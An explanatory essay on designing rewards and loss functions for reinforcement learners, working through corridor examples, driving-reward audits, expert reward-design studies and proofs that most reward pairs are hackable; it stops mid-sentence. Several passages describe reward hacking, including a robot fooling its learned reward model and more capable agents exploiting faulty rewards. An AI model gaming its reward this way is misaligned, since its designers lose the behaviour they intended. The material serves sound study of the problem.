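# Choosing rewards and loss functions for one or many reinforcement learners

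## Evaluation, reward and loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called a reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists robotics, board and video games, manufacturing and energy management among the uses of reinforcement learning.

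Designing a reinforcement learner involves writing a reward and choosing a loss function, the formula the algorithm uses to convert rewards into changes to the agent. Both are hard to get right. An agent can collect a lot of reward while doing something its designer never wanted, and even a reward that describes exactly what the designer wants can give the agent almost nothing to learn from. When several agents learn together, what each one learns also depends on the others' rewards.

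### A corridor with five states

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a reward for each transition, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

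A small corridor, for example, has five states in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in state 0 and can step left or right. A step always moves it to the next state in that direction, except that a step left from state 0 leaves it where it is. Entering state 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions: for each state, a probability for each action. "Always step right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay:

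G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from state 0 to state 4 receives its reward of 1 on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. If it takes two extra steps, the return drops to 0.59. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the agent always steps right | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

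State 4 has value 0 because the episode is over. Each of the other values equals the expected reward for the next step plus 0.9 times the expected value of the state after it. This relation is the Bellman equation, and it also holds when the outcome of a step is random. In a three-cell corridor where one step in five fails, Garrido-Merchán calculates a value of 0.857 two cells from the goal, compared with 0.9 if every step succeeded.

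Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It is often handier than the value of a state alone, because an agent that knows Q only has to pick the action with the largest value. In state 2, Q is 0.9 for stepping right and 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for stepping left, so the agent would step right.

### Three separate choices

The designer of a corridor agent chooses three things that people tend to confuse. The evaluation is the standard by which the designer judges the trained agent, for instance the share of episodes in which it reaches state 4 within ten steps. The training reward is the number the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate, here the 1 for entering state 4. The loss is a function of the agent's adjustable parameters. The learning algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest,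 and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguish evaluation from reward. In their experiments, a fitness function gives a single score to an agent's whole life history, a reward function gives a number to each state along the way, and the agent learns only from the reward. They took this distinction from evolution. Animals have innate rewards because those rewards helped their ancestors reproduce, but no animal learns by counting its descendants. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, allow for a similar gap. The designer may observe things that the agent cannot, in which case the preferences that matter are those over what the designer observes.

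### How a reward becomes a loss

The agents of Singh and colleagues use Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a). After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm forms a target, r + γ max Q(s′, b), where the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′. It then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way to the target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

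If the loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the target, one gradient descent step of size α, with the target held constant, gives exactly the update rule above.

Suppose all the estimates in the corridor start at 0 and α = 0.5. The agent wanders until it steps from state 3 to state 4. The target for that step is 1, the loss is 0.5, and Q(3, right) rises to 0.5. If the agent walks straight to the goal in the next episode, the step from state 2 to state 3 has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so Q(2, right) rises to 0.225, and Q(3, right) then rises to 0.75. If it keeps walking straight to the goal, the effect of the reward moves back one state per episode, and the estimate for state 0 first changes in the fourth episode.

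The loss is a poor measure of how much the agent has learned. Before the first arrival, every estimate and every target is 0, so the loss is 0 even though the agent has learned nothing. The loss jumps to 0.5 at the first arrival, because only then does the agent have something to learn.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, without using the table. *Part 3* of OpenAI's Spinning Up tutorial, on policy optimisation, builds the loss from a batch of recent experience collected with the current policy. Each action in the batch has a weight, and the loss is the average of −log π(a|s) × weight, where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. The weight can be the return of the whole episode or only the sum of the rewards that came after the action, which is less noisy. A gradient step then makes actions with large weights more probable.

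An agent that steps left or right with equal probability in every state happens to walk straight to the goal. The discounted weights for its four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and −log 0.5 is 0.693, so the loss is about 0.60. If the agent improves and steps right with probability 0.8 in every state, the loss on the same batch falls to 0.19. However, the best and worst policies both have a loss of 0, because −log 1 = 0 for an agent that always steps right, and an agent that always steps left never earns any reward.

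Minimising the loss can also make the agent worse. If the reward is instead −1 per step, which still favours the shortest route, and the same lucky walk is the whole batch, then every weight is negative and the loss falls without limit as the probability of stepping right goes to zero. An algorithm that kept minimising this loss would train the agent to avoid the best route in the corridor.

According to OpenAI, the gradient of the policy gradient loss matches the gradient of performance only at the parameters that produced the data, so the connection is gone after the first step. OpenAI says of the loss's value, "The loss function means nothing." The standard practice of subtracting a baseline from the weights in the loss, typically the average return from the state in question, also changes the loss's value without changing its expected gradient. The average return is worth watching during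 training, as is the evaluation if it differs from the training reward.

A value-learning loss based on the Bellman equation can be zero for wrong values when the data have gaps, although only the true values satisfy the equation in every state and for every action. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an example that has two states, no reward anywhere, and a single recorded transition from the first state to the second. Any number C for the first state and C/γ for the second satisfies the equation on that record, though both true values are 0.

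The example also applies to a corridor agent that has recorded the steps 0→1, 1→2 and 2→3 but has never reached the goal. Suppose the agent estimates the values of always stepping right, so that the target for each recorded step is 0.9 times the estimate for stepping right in the next state. The loss is zero if its estimates for stepping right in states 0 to 3 are 72.9, 81, 90 and 100, and also if they are −72.9, −81, −90 and −100. If the estimates for stepping left are all 0 and the agent then picks the action with the higher estimate, it goes right with the first set and left with the second.

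Even with complete data, the Bellman error can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the values. With γ = 0.99 and an average absolute Bellman error of 1 (the error being the difference between the two sides of the equation), Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the average error in the values can lie anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. Value errors that share a sign largely cancel in the equation, so the Bellman error can be small even when the values are far off. In standard benchmark environments, with a million transitions from the policy under study, the method that minimised the Bellman error directly reached the lowest Bellman error, but its values were less accurate than those of a method that held its targets fixed between updates. These experiments measure the accuracy of value estimates for a fixed policy, not how well an agent acts, and an agent with badly inflated values still acts well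 if it ranks its actions correctly.

### What a reward can express

All of this assumes that one number per step can express the designer's goal. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single signal that the agent receives. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. The other two are the focus on modelling environments rather than agents and the treatment of learning as finding a solution rather than as adaptation.

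Bowling and colleagues neither affirm nor reject the hypothesis. They work out what must hold for it to be true. Their starting point is a preference between outcomes, where an outcome is a history of observations and actions or a gamble over several histories. Such a preference has to meet five conditions, the first four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical theory of utility:

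- Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, at the same odds, never reverses the preference between them.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some odds of A against C are exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step t in front of two histories scales the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), whatever the histories are.

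A preference satisfies all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r(t) for each step and a discount γ(t) such that the utility of a step t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t) × utility(h), and this utility ranks outcomes as the designer does. The fifth condition lets the reward depend on the latest step alone. With only the first four, a reward still exists, but computing it may require remembering everything that has happened so far.

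Some ordinary goals cannot be expressed by a reward based only on the latest experience. Suppose a designer accepts any policy that chooses different actions in two states and rejects any that chooses the same action in both. Such a reward determines which actions are best in each state regardless of the choice made in the other, so if both acceptable policies are best, the two rejected policies that mix their choices are best as well. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate a general theorem that they and five co-workers proved in 2021. In any finite environment, there is some set of acceptable policies that no reward of this kind can separate from the rest.

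Risk aversion also causes problems. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty on variance is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. This requires remembering the first draw, so including that draw in the state fixes this case. Limits on a second quantity, such as a taxi's average energy use, can instead violate independence and continuity.

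For goals that meet the conditions, the theorem guarantees that a correct reward exists. It does not cover whether a learner would ever find the behaviour that the reward ranks first, or how long that would take.

### Two faults in a reward

A reward can fail in two ways. The behaviour that earns the most reward may not be what the designer wants, or it may be what the designer wants but hard for the agent to learn from that reward. In Devidze's terms, a designed reward has invariance if the best policies under it are also best under the original reward, and informativeness if it speeds up the agent's learning.

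The first fault appears if the corridor's designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each entry into state 2, to encourage progress. From state 2, the agent can go on to the goal for a return of 0.9. It can also step back and forth forever, collecting the bonus every second step, for a return of 0.45 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.37. The best policy under this reward therefore never reaches state 4. Devidze repeats a textbook case with the same structure, in which a robot earns reward for collecting rubbish and so makes more rubbish to collect. A high score on the training reward with a poor one on the evaluation is usually called reward hacking.

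The original corridor reward has the second fault. Its best policy is the right one, but an agent whose estimates start at zero learns nothing until it first reaches the goal by chance. A random walk from state 0 takes 20 steps on average to do so. If the goal were in state 100, the average would be 10,100 steps, and an agent limited to a few hundred steps per episode would very rarely reach it. Devidze's comparison of methods includes the same trade-off. A reward given only on success is uninformative but preserves the best behaviour, which may change when hand-made bonuses for subgoals are added to guide the agent.

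If an agent with perfect knowledge and unlimited computation would behave badly when given the reward, the reward specifies the wrong goal, and a better learner will only make matters worse. If that agent would behave well but the real one does not, the reward is poorly matched to the learner. Singh and colleagues turned this second case into what is now called the optimal reward problem, the search for whichever reward makes a given agent score best on the evaluation.

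### More than one learner

With several learners, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The agents share a state, each chooses an action, and the joint action determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent receives its own reward and tries to maximise its own discounted return. The rewards may be identical, as in a team, exactly opposed, as in chess, or anything in between.

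To any one agent, the others are part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process only while the others keep their policies fixed. Once they learn too, the value of an action can change even if the physical surroundings do not.

With more than one agent, "the best policy" has no meaning on its own, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. The standard substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game with one state and one step. Each cell in the table gives the row agent's reward first.

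| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both cooperate, either agent can raise its reward from 3 to 5 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that agent can raise its reward from 0 to 1 by defecting as well. If both defect, an agent that switches to cooperation lowers its reward from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. A social dilemma is a game like this one, in which the agents' self-interested choices leave all of them worse off than cooperation would.

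In the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 3 each if they both hunt hares, while a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 1. The game has two equilibria, one where they both hunt the stag and one where they both hunt hares. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. A Q-learner that always takes its highest-rated action cannot represent that policy, and Garrido-Merchán notes that such a learner will cycle for as long as training lasts.

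In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents can do badly without either of the two faults. Each reward can match what that agent's designer cares about, and each agent can learn it perfectly, yet both get 1 when both could have got 3. How bad this is depends on the evaluation. A designer who owns both agents will evaluate the sum of their rewards, which is 2 instead of 6 (for games with costs, the price of anarchy expresses this kind of shortfall as a ratio). Two rival designers will each evaluate only their own agent, and neither can improve that agent's score by retraining it alone.

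## How a hand-written reward comes to ask for the wrong thing

Designers usually write rewards by hand, whether for one agent or several, most often as a weighted sum of a few measurable terms. For a self-driving car, the terms might be distance covered, collisions, fuel and travel time. The designer chooses the terms, how to measure each one and how much weight to give it, then judges the reward by how trained agents behave. A mistake at any of these steps can produce a misspecified reward, meaning that the behaviour that earns the most reward is not the behaviour the designer wants.

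### What the designer leaves out

If a reward omits something, the agent has no incentive to take it into account. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress towards its destination but not for its passengers' comfort, and so may well learn to drive jerkily. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward produces this behaviour everywhere she expects the robot to go. But she never thought of lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through any lava it encounters.

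Some omissions from a reward are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed amount for each.

| Evaluation (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Training reward | Where the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Nowhere |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | The training reward ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
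| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Nowhere |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | The training reward ranks attic and bedroom above the kitchen alone |

Roughly, an omission is safe if everything the designer left out, taken together, matters less than any single thing that remains. This is hard to meet in a task like driving, where many things matter. Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for rewards that include only some of the relevant features. If each further unit of a feature is worth less and takes more to produce than the one before, optimising such a reward can push the evaluation arbitrarily low, because the agent keeps giving up features the reward omits for ever smaller gains in those it includes.

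### Measures that separate from the goal

Designers often reward something that usually accompanies the goal but is easier to measure. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Skalse and colleagues collect examples from machine learning and elsewhere. An evolved electronic circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the learned model that supplied its reward by placing itself between the object and the camera. Universities have turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective.

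In each case, the measure matched the goal for the behaviour people had in mind, but optimisation produced behaviour they had not considered. The mismatch can appear late and suddenly. In several experiments that Skalse and colleagues review, the training reward and the evaluation score rose together for a while, then the evaluation score collapsed as the training reward kept climbing. Checking only the early part of training would have missed the problem.

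Pan and colleagues published the best-known experiments on this in 2022. According to Skalse and colleagues, they wrote faulty rewards by hand for a range of environments, and optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also varied the agents' capability by changing model size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned a higher training reward than weaker ones but did worse on the evaluation, and sometimes behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability. Because Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew were faulty, the five in nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. The trend with capability is more important, because it means that a reward that works for today's agent may fail for a more capable one.

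Carefully made benchmarks have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested the rewards that come with a standard set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots and found that simple scripts could score well on walking and crawling by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

### Weights that approve of crashing

A reward can include the right terms and still weigh them badly. Suppose a car earns 1 for every kilometre, loses 3 for a collision and gets 0 if it stays parked. On a 10 km trip, crashing halfway gives 5 − 3 = 2, so the reward ranks a certain crash above not setting out. Raising the penalty to 20 reverses that order, because the crash now gives −15. The reward may still tolerate far too much risk, however, and a second calculation shows how much. It looks for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked:

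G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Here 0 = 10p − 15(1 − p), so p = 0.6. A car that arrives on 60% of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest travels 20 km per crash. So under this reward, any car that crashes less than once every 20 km should be on the road. With a reward of 1 per kilometre, the crash penalty must be as large as the number of kilometres per crash that the designer would accept, which is hundreds of thousands for a human-like driver.

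Knox and colleagues made these calculations for published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They collected 19 papers and studied 10 of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors for missing details. The calculation was possible for nine of the 10 rewards, and seven of those nine gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine tolerated a crash rate about 2,000 times a rough estimate of the rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.

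Small penalties have a practical purpose. If an agent drives badly at first and each collision carries a large penalty, it may correctly learn not to move, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they object to writing the compromise into the reward that defines the task. The same penalty deters the agent less as its driving improves, so a penalty that suits a beginner becomes too small. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value.

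These two calculations are among eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose for a reward. They treat failing any of the first four checks as a fault and failing any of the others as a warning.

| Check | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, as well as for results? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank pairs of outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 did not |
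| Does it accept the amount of risk that people would? | 9 of 9 accepted more |
| Does a trained agent show bad behaviour that the reward encourages? | One known case, a racing car that hugged the centre of the track |
| Is anything missing that people care about? | No count |
| Do two terms count the same thing, as penalties for collisions and for repairs do? | No count |
| Did the designer tune the reward until the agent behaved well? | 8 of 8 who described their process did |
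| Does the paper leave out part of the reward, the discount, the time step or the conditions that end an episode? | 9 of 10 did |

The comparisons of outcomes are the most useful of these checks, since they need no trained agent and take a few minutes with pen and paper. They depend on people agreeing about which outcome is better, which is easier for a crash and a parked car than for a late arrival and a rough ride. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns the comparison into a score for how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's, but notes that the score can mislead if the person's stated preferences are not their real ones. Driving researchers may not have changed their habits much, since *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still says they pay too little attention to reward design. It adds that a good reward would have to vary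 with region, weather and traffic.

### Tuning by trial and error

The seventh check is for trial-and-error design, in which the designer writes a reward, trains an agent, dislikes something about it, changes the reward and tries again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A reward designed this way may suit only the algorithm and settings it was tested with.

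Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid world adapted from Singh and colleagues. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. The evaluation counts the steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

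They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards, ten agents for each reward and setting, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the evaluation during training. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and compared the rankings. The agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. When they repeated the experiment with 1,000 training runs per setting, agents trained on this reward averaged at least 86,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8 and at most about 20,000 with 0.99.

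Overfitting may not explain all of this. The discount factor helps determine which behaviour earns the most, so changing it can change which behaviour the four numbers reward. The filter on the 5,196 rewards also removed only the most obviously wrong ones. A second experiment avoids some of these problems. It compared four learning algorithms using 107 expert-written rewards, all correct for easy layouts of the grid. The agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. The pair with the highest agreement, both policy-gradient methods, also had the same best reward, which was the evaluation itself (1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise).

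Thirty experts at four American universities, from advanced undergraduates to a postdoctoral researcher, wrote these rewards. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same grid world, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a bonus. Booth and colleagues then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and compared its score with the best possible one. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were correct when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had written a reward that was wrong in some layout of a 4 × 4 or 6 × 6 grid.

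Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the experts overfitted their rewards. That percentage covers only the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Someone who picked the best reward for the algorithm they were using could still be counted as overfitting, so the result is mostly further evidence that good rewards do not transfer between algorithms. Some of the differences were very large, though. One participant gave up a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms for another that scored about 1,000.

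In the recorded sessions, most of the experts (83%) at some point set the four reward values by judging how good each state was. One ranked the states from best to worst and assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to hunger alone, −0.35 to thirst alone and −1 to both. The ranking is sensible, but a learner adds up rewards over time, and the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat. A hungry agent that stays at the water and drinks collects 0.3 on every step. If it sets out for food nine steps away, it has only a 39% chance of getting there without becoming thirsty, and once thirsty it loses 1 per step until it returns to the water.

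Only 30% of the experts mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) also added rewards beyond the evaluation, although every available algorithm could learn from the evaluation alone. The study covers one task and one hour of work per person. However, designers of real systems usually lack the simple world and exact statement of the goal that its participants had.

### Why almost any pair of rewards can conflict

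It would help to know in advance that a training reward is safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues give this idea an exact meaning. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

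If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. This means that if an agent is trained on one reward and evaluated on the other, switching between policies in the set can never improve its training score while lowering its evaluation score.

A pair of rewards is trivially unhackable if both rank all policies identically or if one gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other pairs are unhackable when the policy set includes every stochastic policy. In the cleaning robot example, a training reward of 1, 1, 0 never conflicted with an evaluation of 1, 1, 1 as long as the robot either cleaned a room or did not. The pair becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the training reward and 1 on the evaluation, while cleaning only the attic with probability one half scores 0.5 on both. The training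 reward therefore ranks the random policy higher, and the evaluation ranks it lower.

The general proof treats each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so a reward has a direction in which the return increases. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. This conflict is avoidable only if the set of policies does not allow that step. Considering only policies that are close to the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic, therefore does not help, since both sets still allow small steps in every direction. With a finite list of policies, the gaps between points are large enough that every reward has a partner that never conflicts with it,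 is not constant, and ranks the policies differently.

This test is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it may be too strict. It counts a conflict even if no training run would find the only offending policy. It also treats both directions of conflict alike, so a dishwashing robot's reward fails if some policy washes no dishes but solves climate change, though that gives little reason to distrust the reward. Calling a reward hackable therefore means only that hacking is possible. The theorem does show that, contrary to a common hope, a designer cannot write a narrow reward for a narrow task and be sure that optimising it will never harm anything else people value.

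The same is true of rewards learned from people's judgements, which developers commonly use to train language models. Skalse and colleagues call learned rewards "almost certainly hackable" and advise using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. Later work has looked for weaker guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward is unhackable relative to just two policies, the best one under the repaired reward and a fixed reference policy. This guarantee addresses designers' common question of whether training will leave them with a worse policy than the one they started with.

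### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is based on the idea that if designers will make mistakes, an agent could take its reward less literally. Singh and colleagues had studied agents too limited to make full use of a reward, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer is limited. The agent then treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and how much it can learn from that evidence depends on the environment the designer had in mind.

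The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they expect the agent to operate. If w* stands for the weights of the designer's true goal and w for the weights the designer wrote down, then

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β × the expected score under w* of the behaviour that w produces in the training environment).

The number β measures how good the designer is at this job. Applying Bayes' rule to the formula gives the probability of each possible goal given w. An exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. In one approximation, the agent works out how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the goal from them.

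Alice's training environment has no lava, so the agent would behave the same there whether her true goal penalises lava, rewards it or ignores it. The written reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the agent stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start, though it has learned a good deal about grass and dirt. The agent then samples goals that fit the evidence and picks the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Some of these goals penalise lava heavily, so the agent goes around it.

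Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. The agent that inferred the goal entered lava cells less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even with no lava detector and only 50 raw numbers describing each cell. Both agents did worse when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets labelled each cell first. The literal agent went wrong because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The other agent had to infer the goal from behaviour planned on the labels, which was harder because the labels are not a linear function of the raw numbers.

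The method makes the agent avoid anything unfamiliar, good or bad, so an agent that steers around lava will also steer around an unexpected pot of gold. The method can find the true goal only if that goal is among the ones it considers, and in these experiments every goal it considered was a weighted sum of the features. If the agent saw terrain only as colour values, probably no such sum would come close to what Alice wants. Planning for the worst case also requires comparing each goal's scores with a reference point, such as the starting state, and the choice of reference point noticeably changed the results.

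The weakest part of inverse reward design is its assumption about designers. Booth and colleagues regard their study as support for the method, because many of their experts' rewards were right in some layouts and wrong in others. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layouts, usually because the experts shared a habit of rating states one by one. The formula treats errors as random and independent, so an agent that relied on it would treat a shared habit as information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list biased designers and tests with human subjects as future work.

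Later methods use more input from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), people write a separate reward for each environment, and the program infers a common goal from all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for new environments where the current reward is likely to go wrong and shows them to the designer, who revises the reward. In tests with simulated designers, this led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or by how difficult they looked. One environment it found was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy, but the self-driving car crashed there.

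## Why the designer's own goal can be a poor reward to learn from

The rewards in the previous section all contained a mistake. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that even a reward with no mistake, one that adds up to exactly the designer's evaluation of the agent's behaviour, can be a poor reward to give the agent. Real agents plan only so far ahead, remember only so much and often have a faulty model of their surroundings. An agent with limits like these, called a bounded agent, may score higher on the evaluation if it learns from a different reward.

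In the five-state corridor, the designer wants the agent to reach state 4 as fast as possible, and the reward of 1 for arriving, discounted for delay, expresses that goal exactly. The agent knows the layout but looks only two steps ahead, and it tosses a coin when both directions look equally good. In states 0 and 1, no two-step plan reaches the goal, so every plan is worth 0 and the agent moves at random. It takes six steps on average to reach state 2, where the goal comes within range, and then two more to finish. If the designer adds 0.01 for every step to the right, the agent walks straight there in four steps instead of eight. An agent that looks four steps ahead takes four steps with either reward.

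### From evolution to agent design

The idea goes back to Singh and colleagues, who asked in 2009 which rewards evolution would favour. They tried 3,240 rewards in the food-and-water grid world that Booth and colleagues later adapted. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, lowering the reward by 0.04 when a hungry agent was also thirsty. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agents did not eat often enough.

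In a second grid world, food appeared in closed boxes only during the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward favoured opening boxes from the start, so the agents had already learned to open them when the food arrived. A follow-up article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that rewards for curiosity and rewards for eating differ only by degree, in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success.

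Sorg and colleagues replaced evolution with a human designer and asked when training an agent on a reward other than the one used to evaluate it gives better results. They concluded that a different reward can make up for an agent's limits, and that the kind of reward that helps depends on the kind of limit.

### The optimal reward problem

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, his doctoral thesis, writes the designer's task as a formula:

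R* = arg max over R in 𝓡 of E[U(h) | h ~ M⟨G(R)⟩]

G(R) is the agent trained with reward R, and M⟨G(R)⟩ is the distribution of histories it produces in the environment M. U(h) is the evaluation of a history h, and 𝓡 is the set of rewards the designer will consider. The optimal reward R* is the one in 𝓡 whose agent has the highest average evaluation. Because the formula includes the agent, two agents in the same environment can have different optimal rewards even if the designer wants the same thing from both.

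If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, meaning the one that matches the evaluation, then R* can never do worse than that reward, because R* is the candidate with the highest score. This holds for any agent and any environment, but only if R* truly has the highest score. A designer who estimates each candidate's score from a few runs may pick one that was merely lucky. Sorg and colleagues guarded against this in their foraging experiments by retesting the chosen rewards in much longer runs.

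It is harder to say whether R* does strictly better. Sorg notes that an agent that is bad at maximising one reward will usually be bad at maximising others too, so it isn't obvious that changing the reward should help. The corridor example proves that strict gains are possible. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that such gains occur for many environments and many kinds of agent, based on experiments rather than a proof.

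### Six agents and their order

Sorg and colleagues define six agents to state the conjecture exactly. An agent's settings, such as its planning depth or learning rate, are everything about it except its reward.

| | Settings the designer already uses | Best settings within the designer's limits | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | A | B | C |
| Best reward in the set | D | E | F |

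Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more options, which cannot lower the best score. So A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F, and B ≤ E. Either B or D may be higher, since better settings may raise the score more or less than a better reward does.

The difference between B and C is how much a designer who trains only on the evaluation loses because of the agent's limits. The main conjecture is that a better reward often recovers some of this loss, so that B < E ≤ C. A further conjecture is that C and F score the same, because an agent without limits can maximise the evaluation directly. (The 2010 paper states this for E and F, but its reasoning fits C and F, and Sorg's thesis states it for that pair.) Together, the two conjectures imply that a separate reward helps less as agents improve.

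Finding the best settings is usually intractable, so the experiments compare A with D. They train one agent with typical settings on the designer's reward, then search for a reward that improves its score. A gain shows that the new reward helps that agent, but better settings might have helped as much.

### An agent that cannot plan far enough

Four of the five experiments involve a bird looking for worms in a 3 × 3 grid. In the first two, the rows are dead-end corridors with walls between them, and one worm sits at the right end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The evaluation is the average number of worms eaten per step, and the designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise.

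In the experiment on planning depth, the bird sees everything, including the worm. It learns how its actions change the world by counting what happened after each one, then plans d steps ahead with the recursion

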